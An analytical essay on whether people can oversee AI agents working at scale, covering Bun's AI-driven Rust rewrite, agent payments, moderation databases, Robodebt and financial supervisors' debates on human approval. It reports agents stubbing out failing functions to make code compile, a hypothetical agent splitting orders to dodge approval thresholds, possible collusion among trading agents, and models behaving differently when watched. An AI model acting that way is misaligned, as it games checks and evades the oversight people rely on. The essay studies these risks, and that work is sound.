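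In May 2026 a single engineer, Jarred Sumner, directed AI agents that rewrote Bun from one programming language, Zig, into another, Rust, in 11 days. Bun is a large program for building and running JavaScript software, and it has over 22 million downloads a month. Sumner had created it in Zig, which requires programmers to decide when to release each piece of memory. A program that releases memory too early may crash, and one that never releases it may slowly use up the computer's memory. Bun had many bugs of both kinds. Rust releases most memory automatically, and its compiler (the tool that turns code into a working program) rejects code with many of these mistakes.

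Sumner (2026), in *Rewriting Bun in Rust*, gives a detailed account of the work. Anthropic had bought Bun in December 2025, so he was describing his employer's product. He used a pre-release version of Claude Fable 5 and proceeded as follows:

- Sumner spent about three hours with Claude working out how to express Zig's patterns in Rust, which Claude wrote up as a guide.
- Agents read every data field in the program, traced how the code used it and recorded how long its memory had to last.
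- After a trial on three files, up to 64 agents at a time translated all 1,448. One agent wrote each piece, two others looked for faults and another applied the corrections.
- Agents then fixed about 16,000 compiler errors, and kept repairing the program until it passed all of its tests.

The second step is a good example of AI-assisted comprehension. Zig had not required anyone to write this information down, and tracing it by hand through 535,496 lines of code would have been a lot of work for a person. Both Sumner and the agents learned something from the resulting table that they needed to know about the old program to change it safely.

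AI has continued to look for flaws since the rewrite. An automatic tool feeds unusual inputs to the parts of Bun that read files. When an input exposes a bug, Claude reproduces it and proposes a repair, which people review. By July the tool had run this code 100 billion times, leading to about 15 proposed repairs. People therefore had to read very little compared with the amount of testing, as with a computer-checked proof.

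The computing would have cost about $165,000 at list prices. Sumner estimates that the same work would have taken three engineers a year. A commenter in the forum discussion *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite* objects that this price leaves out the work still needed to turn a literal translation into normal Rust. The objection to the cost figure is fair, though Sumner deliberately put off that work to keep the two versions easy to compare.

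### What the tests established

Bun's tests were written in TypeScript, so they could run unchanged on both the old version and the Rust one. On Linux there were 60,624 tests, containing about 1.39 million checks. The Rust version passed the whole suite on every platform before Sumner merged it on 14 May, and he confirmed that the tests were really running. Passing showed that the Rust version behaved as required in the cases the tests covered, but not how it behaved in other cases.

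In *My Thoughts on the Bun Rust Rewrite*, Andrew Kelley, the creator of Zig, asks why tests that had missed so many bugs in the Zig code should be good enough for a million lines of unreviewed Rust (Kelley, 2026). He is right that the tests could not show that Bun was free of bugs, but the translation only had to avoid making Bun worse. Rust's compiler also checks for kinds of memory error that the tests could miss. AI agents checked every line of the code and Sumner read a lot of it himself, so it was not entirely unreviewed.

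By July, Sumner knew of 19 faults that the translation had introduced, or about one for every 28,000 lines of Zig, and his team had fixed them all. Most came from code that looks the same in both languages but behaves differently. In one case, a line that checked a result also carried out a necessary step. Zig always ran the line, but Rust removed it from the finished program, so the step never happened. The version that developers use for testing still worked.

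Another fault came from a temporary number an agent had left in the code, with a comment that a later phase would replace it. The temporary number reduced how many long file names Bun could handle from 8.4 million to about 270,000, and some real projects reached that limit. Anyone who read the comment could have seen that the work was unfinished.

The AI reviewers missed these faults too. They saw only the changed code, not the author's reasoning, and were told to assume the code was wrong. This arrangement caught many bugs, including a memory error in code that compiled and looked plausible. But the reviewers and the author were all Claude, so they may have missed some of the same faults. Sumner does not report how many faults a different model would have found.

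The new version also fixed 128 bugs from the last Zig version. When Bun built the same project 2,000 times in a row, memory use reached 6,745 MB in the old version but levelled off at about 609 MB in the new one. Prisma, a company that runs databases and applications, independently found a similar improvement. When it ran one script on both versions, memory use passed 900 MB after about 96 rounds in the old version but peaked at around 118 MB over 4,096 rounds in the new one.

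Kelley points out that Bun's team could have made some of the changes to size and speed in Zig, so not every improvement is due to Rust. About 4% of the new code is in blocks marked "unsafe", where Rust relaxes some of its memory checks. In *Bun 1.4 Rust rewrite is not looking good*, Tero Piirainen, a developer who uses Bun, takes this as a sign that the rewrite failed to deliver the promised safety. That seems too harsh, because most of these blocks are only one line long and a maintainer can now search for the risky code, which had no such label in Zig.

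### What the supervising engineer understood

At their fastest, the agents wrote about 1,300 lines of code a minute. The finished change added 1,009,272 lines, which would take a full working year to read at 500 lines an hour. Instead of reading it all, Sumner compared parts of the old and new code side by side and checked that the reviewing agents were catching real differences and following the guides. When something went wrong, he usually changed the agents' instructions and let them redo the work.

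He understood the process well enough to intervene. When he asked the agents to make the code compile, some replaced functions that had errors with empty ones. He also noticed suspiciously long comments that justified workarounds. He told the reviewers to reject any code that needed a paragraph to defend it, and the problem stopped within a few hours. The tests would probably have exposed many of the empty functions later, but he had recognised the pattern without reading every file.

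Sumner could also explain the new code's structure, because it was the same as the old code's. He writes that anyone who understands the Zig version understands the Rust one, and the samples he gives match almost line by line. His team's knowledge of Bun therefore still applied after every file had changed. This was because the translation was literal. If agents had designed a better program from scratch, the team might have got cleaner code that nobody knew.

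Predicting how the rewrite would go was harder. Sumner did not expect it to work when he began, and the 19 faults appeared in places that neither he nor the agents had thought to check. He had announced the first stable Rust version for 7 July, but it came out on 20 August. Software is often late for ordinary reasons, so the delay is only weak evidence about his understanding of the code.

### What has happened since

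The Rust version was in wide use before its official release. Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, had run on it since 17 June. Sumner reports that Claude Code started 10% faster on Linux but hardly anyone noticed the change. Willison (2026), an independent developer, confirmed the switch to Rust by finding the names of 563 Rust files inside the copy of Claude Code on his computer.

*Bun 1.4* (Jarred, Ciro and colleagues, 2026) reports that the stable release fixed more than 2,900 issues that had built up since version 1.3. The next release fixed 202 more, and the one on 10 October another 166. *Bun v1.4.3* (Sumner, 2026) also announces a new tool for checking TypeScript code, which is itself a translation of an existing program and passes all of TypeScript's official conformance tests. The lists of fixes do not separate old bugs from ones the rewrite caused, so they show that the team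 is busy but not whether the translation was sound.

Version 1.4 also contained dozens of deliberate changes to how Bun behaves. For example, according to Bun's release notes, some scheduled jobs now follow the computer's local time instead of UTC. If a job runs at the wrong hour after an upgrade, its owner has to work out whether the cause is a translation error or an intended change. Releasing the translation first and the other changes later would have made this much easier.

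The volume of work has also grown greatly. Shortly before the release, Piirainen counted 15,800 commits (recorded changes) in a month from Bun's AI account, compared with 790 from Sumner. If the five people who signed the release announcement had spent all their working hours reviewing the AI's commits, they would have had a little over three minutes per commit. Many commits are small steps within one larger change, so the review burden is probably lower. But the project also had more than 5,000 proposed changes waiting, over eleven times as many as React, a widely used JavaScript library.

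Sumner says that most of Bun's proposed changes used to come from people prompting Claude, and now come from "Claude prompting Claude". These changes are harder for maintainers to understand than the rewrite was, because the rewrite translated a program the team already knew, while a new feature has no familiar original. Nobody appears to have tested whether Bun's maintainers can explain the changes merged since May, so the project's success shows that AI can maintain working software at this pace, but not that people understand the changes as they are made.

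### Why software is a favourable case

Programmers have kept complete records of their work for decades. Bun's translation left 6,502 commits, each showing exactly what changed, and anyone can read them because the project is public. An investigator can find when a fault entered the program by testing older versions until the fault disappears. If purchasing agents negotiate by phone or through a supplier's private system, their employer may have no comparable record.

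Developers can also repeat a test. Prisma could run the same script on two versions of Bun and attribute the difference in results to the software. A company can't repeat a day of purchasing with a different agent to see whether its suppliers would have offered better prices.

Most changes to code are reversible. Cautious users could stay on the last Zig version while others tried the new one, and a developer who finds a fault can restore the previous version. But restoring code does not undo what the software has already done in the outside world. Knight Capital could not take back the trades its faulty program had made, even though it could replace the program.

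If maintainers lose track of AI-written code despite these advantages, that is a bad sign for fields that lack them. It would not be conclusive, because AI output has probably grown faster in software than anywhere else, and a field where it grows more slowly might cope with weaker tools. Good results in software are weaker evidence about other fields, because they depend on conditions that other organisations would have to create. Sumner could trust a million lines he had mostly not read because Bun already had more than a million checks of what it was supposed to do. Few purchasing departments have a large collection of past decisions marked as right or wrong. They could build one before they hand the work to agents, while the people who made those decisions are still there to mark them.

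## Payments, public decisions and supervision at high volume

Payments, welfare decisions and patent filings rarely come with the complete public records and repeatable tests that software developers have. They do leave some records, but what an overseer can learn from them varies widely.

### How much AI agents buy

Breeden (2026), a deputy governor of the Bank of England, says in the speech *Agents of change* that consumers and merchants have so far used AI agents mainly for recommendations, with people still making the payments. Technology companies, payment systems and merchants are working to automate payment too, so that a customer could tell an agent to "refill my fridge" and leave the rest to it.

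The Bank and the Financial Conduct Authority (FCA), another UK financial supervisor, asked financial firms how much independence they give their agents. Business Quarter's *Bank warns over autonomous financial AI* (2026) reports the results, published in October:

| Type of agent in use | Share of firms |
|---|---|
| Supports decisions that stay under human control | 80% |
| Acts within defined restrictions | 46% |
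| Has conditional autonomy | 22% |
| Has broad autonomy | 2% |

The shares add up to more than 100% because a firm can use several types. The shares are of firms, not actions, so a bank with one experimental agent counts as much as a bank with thousands. The survey shows that few firms let agents act freely, but it doesn't measure how many machine-to-machine transactions take place.

Transaction counts from public payment ledgers are easy to misread. In 2025 Coinbase, a cryptocurrency company, introduced x402, which lets software pay other software over the web. When a program requests data, the seller's server replies with a price. The program pays in a stablecoin, a digital token whose value follows the dollar, and repeats its request. A purchase can cost less than a cent. The number of x402 payments jumped in October 2025, largely because people used it to create and trade a speculative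 token.

Tests and deliberate inflation both add transactions that aren't real purchases. If a developer makes 100,000 one-cent transfers between two of their own accounts, the ledger gains 100,000 transactions worth $1,000 in total. To count real purchases, an analyst would exclude money that returns to the sender and accounts with a common source of funds, and check that the seller offers a real service and that unrelated customers buy from it again. Even then, the ledger doesn't show whether an AI agent chose to buy or an ordinary script paid a bill on schedule.

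Published transaction totals are therefore best treated as upper limits on what AI agents buy. The better evidence for 2026 comes from the Bank's Financial Policy Committee, which watches for threats to the whole financial system. According to Business Quarter, the committee judged in November that the use of agents in the system's most important functions was limited.

### What a payment record reveals

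When a person pays by card, the bank usually assumes that the person wanted the purchase. When an AI agent pays, the bank needs to know which system started the payment, whom it was acting for and what it was authorized to do. Business Quarter reports that the Financial Policy Committee also found it unresolved who is liable and who compensates the customer when an automated transaction goes wrong.

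Google's Agent Payments Protocol, announced in September 2025, is meant to record this authority. Customers digitally sign the exact basket and price if they are present, or sign instructions in advance if they are not, including limits such as a maximum price. A merchant or bank can later check the signature and compare the purchase with the instructions, which takes little work because what the customer authorized is in writing.

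Suppose a customer authorises up to £2,000 for a week in Lisbon, and the agent books a hotel for £1,900. The signed record proves that the customer gave the instruction and that the price was within the limit, but it does not show why the agent chose that hotel. The agent might have compared forty hotels or accepted the first offer, as agents often did in the simulated marketplace. It might also have obeyed an instruction hidden in the hotel's description.

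To find out, an investigator would need the offers the agent received, the web pages it read and the version of the model that was running. The customer's AI provider, the hotel and the booking site may each hold part of this. Keeping all of it would help with individual disputes but would also create a detailed history of what people want and can afford. As volume grows, storing and searching these records will cost more, as the operators of the US stock market's audit trail found.

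### Five hundred years of moderation decisions

The European Union's Digital Services Act requires companies that host users' content, whatever their size, to give a reason whenever they remove or restrict it. The largest platforms have had to send every such statement to a public database since 2023, and other platforms, except small ones, since February 2024. Each entry records the type of restriction, the rule the content broke, and whether software detected the content or made the decision.

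In *The Digital Services Act's Transparency Database*, Amaury Trujillo, Tiziano Fagni and Stefano Cresci studied the database's first 100 days, when eight large social media platforms submitted about 353 million entries. Reading them at ten seconds each would take one person about 545 working years. But an analyst with ordinary software can count them in an afternoon, because they all have the same format.

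*Content Moderation on Social Media in the EU*, by Chiara Drolsbach and Nicolas Pröllochs, drew on such counts, covering 156 million statements from two months, and found that automated systems detected and decided most cases. It also found that TikTok reported more than 350 times as many decisions per user as X, and that X said it used no automation.

The difference could mean that TikTok's users broke more rules, that TikTok enforced its rules more strictly, or that the two companies counted different things as a decision. Trujillo and colleagues compared the entries with the platforms' own transparency reports and found many inconsistencies, of which X had the most. The platforms fill in the forms themselves, so the database may not match what happened.

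More seriously, the database does not contain the posts. A researcher can see that a platform automatically removed a video for hate speech, but can't watch the video to judge whether the platform was right. The entries also don't show what the platform wrongly left online. Better AI would not fill either gap. If approved researchers could examine a fairly small random sample of the original posts in confidence, they would learn more about the error rate than they would from another billion entries.

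### Robodebt had a simple rule

A high-volume system can do great harm even when anyone could understand it. Between 2015 and 2019, Australia's government used a largely automated scheme, later known as Robodebt, to claim money back from people who had received welfare payments. The scheme used no advanced AI, and its main rule was to divide one number by another.

Welfare payments in Australia depend on income in each fortnight, but the tax office's records showed income over longer periods, often a whole year. The scheme divided the yearly figure by 26 and treated the result as the person's income in every fortnight. Suppose someone earned A$2,000 a fortnight for half the year, then lost the job and correctly claimed benefits for the other half. The yearly income of A$26,000 becomes A$1,000 in every fortnight, so the person appears to have failed to report earnings while on benefits and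 receives a demand for money they do not owe.

Before Robodebt, officials checked about 20,000 such mismatches a year themselves. At its peak, the scheme started about 20,000 cases a week. It also shifted the checking to recipients, who had to find payslips that were sometimes years old to prove the calculation wrong. Justice Bernard Murphy of the Federal Court later found that the government had unlawfully demanded at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million of it.

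Government lawyers had advised in 2014, before the scheme began, that averaging income in this way did not fit the law, so a lack of comprehension does not explain why the scheme lasted. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a member of the tribunal that heard welfare appeals, ruled against one of the debts for the same reason. The department did not appeal, and other recipients could not rely on the ruling because the tribunal did not publish decisions of that kind. The government conceded the point only in November 2019, when one recipient's case reached the Federal Court.

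An official could also have measured the problem at any time by comparing a few hundred random debts with the recipients' payslips, but nobody had both the willingness and the authority to act on the answer. Robodebt is therefore poor evidence that operations outgrow comprehension, and so are other automated failures unless an investigation shows that nobody could have explained them at the time. It better supports the worry that automation lets an institution multiply a mistake about fifty-fold without hiring more people who might object.

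### Surges in filings

Public offices can also lose control of their workload when people send them far more submissions than usual. Japan received 82,188 patent applications in December 2025, about 2.7 times as many as in November. It usually receives around 300,000 a year, so more than a quarter of a normal year's applications arrived in one month.

Inventors are unlikely to have become 2.7 times as productive between November and December. A jump that sudden looks more like bulk filing by a few applicants than a change in how thousands of companies work, although surges of this kind are a warning of overload in Hiroki Naito's model of review capacity. AI would make bulk filing much cheaper, but a monthly total doesn't show who drafted the applications or how.

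The effect on examiners will also take time to appear. Japan's patent office examines an application only on request, and applicants have three years to make that request. Filing costs ¥14,000, while examination costs ¥138,000 plus ¥4,000 for each claim. An applicant who files thousands of AI-drafted applications on speculation may therefore abandon most of them. If so, the surge will mainly add documents that examiners have to search when checking whether later inventions are new. If applicants do pay for examination, examiners could face the extra work at any time until the end of 2028.

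In October 2025 the computer science section of arXiv, a server where scientists post papers before publication, stopped accepting survey articles and opinion papers that had not already passed peer review elsewhere. AI had made such papers quick to write, and arXiv's volunteer moderators, who check that papers are suitable but do not review them fully, could not keep up. In January 2026 arXiv also stopped letting new authors qualify to submit with only an email address at a university or research institute. Those with no earlier paper on the site needed a personal endorsement from an established author.

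Both rules save moderators time because they depend on facts that are easy to check, but journals and endorsers now do more of the review work. The rules also exclude some good papers, particularly by newcomers who know nobody in the field. arXiv needs the rules because such papers are hard to recognise.

### Supervisors with their own agents

Supervisors are also adopting AI quickly. Technology Record's *Agentic AI marks new operational phase for financial services* reports that the Bank of England has given AI to every employee. Its 5,800 staff had 2,000 agents, and the Bank expected the number to reach 5,000. These counts have the same weakness as the survey of firms, because an agent that drafts meeting notes counts as much as one that finds a dangerous concentration of loans.

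*Project Hertha* (2025) comes closer to measuring what supervisory technology achieves. The Bank for International Settlements, which central banks own, worked with the Bank of England to test whether an AI model with data on payments between all banks could help each bank find criminals' accounts. They used simulated data with 1.8 million accounts and 308 million transactions, so they knew which accounts were criminal.

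With the model's help, banks found 12% more of those accounts than they did alone. For kinds of crime they had not seen before, the improvement was 26%. Much of the benefit probably came from having data on payments across banks. If money passes through six accounts at six banks in an hour, each bank has a record of one deposit and one withdrawal, while the payment system has a record of the whole chain.

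These gains are useful but modest for a tool that had access to every payment. The simulated criminals also did not change their methods in response, whereas real ones would. If only 1% of honest customers in a population of 1.8 million set off an alarm, investigators have to clear about 18,000 innocent people.

Breeden wants central banks to go further than detection. She suggested that agents could combine many kinds of data to work out how the current situation might go wrong. They might use a "digital twin", a simulation of the financial system and the firms in it. This would help with prediction, the part of comprehension that supervisors lacked most in 2008. But the simulation would still have to model what each bank's agents will do, which the banks themselves may not know.

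Supervisors' capacity is also limited by the time they take to agree on rules. Breeden noted that by 2024 the length of software tasks that the best AI models could complete was doubling about every four months. The Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulators internationally, published draft guidance on AI on 10 June 2026 and the final version on 15 October. That is fast for an international body, but at the rate Breeden cited, the length of tasks AI could complete would have doubled between the draft and the final version.

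### Human approval or human responsibility

Officials agree that people should stay in charge of AI agents, but they disagree about what those people should do. Breeden said in a speech that supervisors' existing rules "were not built to contemplate autonomous agents" and that it was unrealistic to rely on a person to approve everything agents do. Seers (2026) described the speech as a potential change of policy, after the Bank had insisted for years that existing rules were enough. At the same event, Breeden compared AI models to teenagers, who deny things they have done and behave differently when someone is watching. She still wanted a person to be responsible for each model.

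That distinction between approval and responsibility had come up a month earlier. *Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (Alexander, 2026) reports that executives of the Bank and the FSB suggested that keeping overall accountability matters more than having a person in the loop. Under this approach, a bank's head of trading might never see an agent's individual trades but would answer for the losses. That gives the head of trading a reason to test the agent, limit its positions and keep its logs.

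Making someone responsible for an agent does not enable them to understand it. Knight Capital's managers were responsible for their software, but they did not know that no limit was connected to it. Punishing a manager afterwards may encourage others to be careful, but it works less well if no reasonable test would have revealed the fault.

The FSB put more weight on human approval. The Star's *Global watchdog calls for tighter controls on agentic AI in finance* (2026) reports that the FSB recommended in its June draft that humans approve high-risk actions, such as transactions above a set size. The FSB also warned that agents might depart from a firm's intentions without staff noticing or being able to step in quickly. It accepted that human review has limits at scale and suggested that banks use AI to monitor AI, according to The Asian Banker's *Financial Stability Board points banks towards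 AI monitoring AI*.

The FSB's final version was stricter. It asked for more intensive human oversight of riskier uses and clear triggers for an agent to stop and seek approval, according to Reuters' *Global financial watchdog calls for more human oversight of agentic AI* (2026). It also dropped the FSB's earlier advice to treat agents as "synthetic employees", on the grounds that they do not reason like people and may interpret goals in unexpected ways. This seems wise, because a manager who asks for cost cuts can assume that an employee will keep the fire insurance, but should probably tell an agent to keep it.

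Breeden objected to requiring approval for all actions, and the FSB wants it only for some, so their positions differ less than they seem to. The difficulty is choosing what should trigger approval. If orders above £10,000 need it, an agent that has learned that approval causes delays might split a £12,000 order into three of £4,000. A firm can respond by applying the threshold to the total of related orders, but then it needs a rule for deciding which orders are related.

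Triggers of this kind also miss harm that arises from many small actions. Suppose two million customers each let an agent manage £5,000 of savings. If one bank lowers its interest rate, or a rumour about it spreads, the agents could move £10 billion within minutes. No single transfer would be large enough to need approval, and each might be sensible for the customer. In March 2023, customers of Silicon Valley Bank tried to withdraw $42 billion in one day, and the bank failed. Agents that all react to the same signal could leave even less time to respond.

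According to Business Quarter, the Financial Policy Committee warned in November that such movements could cause harm even if every agent worked as intended. *The Mills Review* from the FCA similarly predicts that the main risk will shift from harm within one firm to harm across the system as agents gain autonomy. In *Rethinking regulation for the age of AI* (2026), Nikhil Rathi, the FCA's chief executive, said the regulator would pay more attention to system-wide risk because AI is changing faster than traditional regulation can. Approving single transactions or holding single firms responsible does not address system-wide risk, so somebody has to monitor the whole market.

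Concern about AI in finance has grown faster than the observed problems. In October 2025 Jonathan Hall, a member of the Bank of England's Financial Policy Committee, told Parliament that the Bank saw no systemic risk from AI in financial markets at the time (Commons, *BOE Currently Sees No Systemic AI Risk*). By April 2026 the committee thought the risks were likely to increase, potentially rapidly, and asked for more work on agents in payments and markets (Bank of England, *Response to TSC inquiry report on AI in financial services*). In November Hall warned that AI trading agents could collude, make prices more volatile and threaten the supply of willing buyers and sellers (Jakubowski, 2026, *Bank of England warns AI trading agents could amplify market stress*).

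These warnings rest on reasoning and simulations because, as Breeden acknowledged, trading firms still use autonomous AI mostly for lower-risk work such as research. Officials have no real crash caused by AI agents to study. The warnings are therefore best treated as forecasts, but supervisors should still write some rules before a crash happens.

### Designs for markets of agents

Nenad Tomašev and colleagues at Google DeepMind propose designing AI agent markets that people can oversee. *Virtual Agent Economies* (2025) classifies these markets by whether someone designed them or they emerged on their own, and by how easily their effects pass into the ordinary economy. The researchers expect that, without deliberate effort, a huge agent economy will emerge with almost nothing separating it from the human one.

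A market fully separate from the real economy could use credits that can't be exchanged for money, so no one would lose their savings if its agents colluded or panicked. But no one could buy groceries with those credits, so a useful market needs some connections to the real economy. A company could, for example, let agents bargain freely with credits and require a check only when a deal leads to a real payment. An overseer has fewer places to watch when these connections are few and narrow.

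The proposal also relies on agents carrying digitally signed credentials that show whom they represent, what they may do and how they have behaved before. Other agents could refuse to deal with any agent without them. AI systems would monitor transactions as they happen and pass difficult cases up to more careful review, with human experts at the top.

Such layers can greatly reduce the number of cases people review. If agents make ten million transactions a day and the first layer flags one in a thousand, 10,000 go to the second. If that layer settles 95% of them, people receive 500. But if volume grows tenfold and the two filters do not improve, people receive 5,000. They can keep up only if the share of cases that reaches them falls as fast as volume rises. The layers might achieve that by getting better at settling cases or merely by becoming less cautious, and the number of cases reaching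 people would be the same either way.

A second paper by Tomašev and colleagues, *Distributional AGI Safety* (2025), considers the possibility that a group of narrower AI agents, hiring one another for tasks, will match people across most intellectual work before any single system does. One agent might find data, another analyse it and a third write the report. Testing each agent separately would then miss what the group can do. The paper recommends four layers of protection: market design, safety standards for each agent, monitoring of the whole group, and outside regulation.

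The monitoring the paper proposes would look for patterns among agents, such as a tight cluster that increasingly works together on harder and harder tasks. This addresses the main weakness of approving transactions one by one, but monitors would again have to search for patterns without knowing exactly what to look for. The paper presents its protections as a research agenda and doesn't measure how well they work.

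People have tried several of the parts separately. Stock exchanges have used circuit breakers for decades, with mixed results. Card companies use layered monitoring, in which software scores payments for fraud in a fraction of a second and staff investigate some of the suspicious ones. Cardholders complain about payments they did not make, and the companies learn from every complaint. Overseers of agents may lack this advantage, because a customer whose agent paid 10% too much may never find out.

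So far, separation exists mainly in simulations. In Project Logos, the Bank of England, the Bank for International Settlements and Germany's central bank let AI agents manage portfolios in an artificial market to learn which design features lead the agents to buy or sell together. In the real economy, Business Quarter reports that some financial institutions have restricted outside agents' access to customers' accounts. This is a crude form of separation, and banks may also like it because it keeps competitors away.

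The proposals conflict with another of the supervisors' aims. Breeden wants to avoid a payment system that splits into "walled gardens", in which each AI company's agents can deal only with certain merchants. Shared standards would give customers more choice and make records easier to search by putting them in one format. But shared standards would also let a fault or a panic spread further. Designers could reduce the conflict by standardising the records while limiting how much money can move between parts of the market in an hour. No one appears to have tested that combination with real purchases.

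Breeden also raised the possibility of a switch that would limit or stop trading across a whole market if faulty AI models caused a collapse. Closing a payment system would do more harm than closing a stock market for an hour, because people couldn't buy food or medicine. A supervisor would therefore need to be able to halt only the agents that run on the faulty model, which requires each payment to identify the model as well as the customer.
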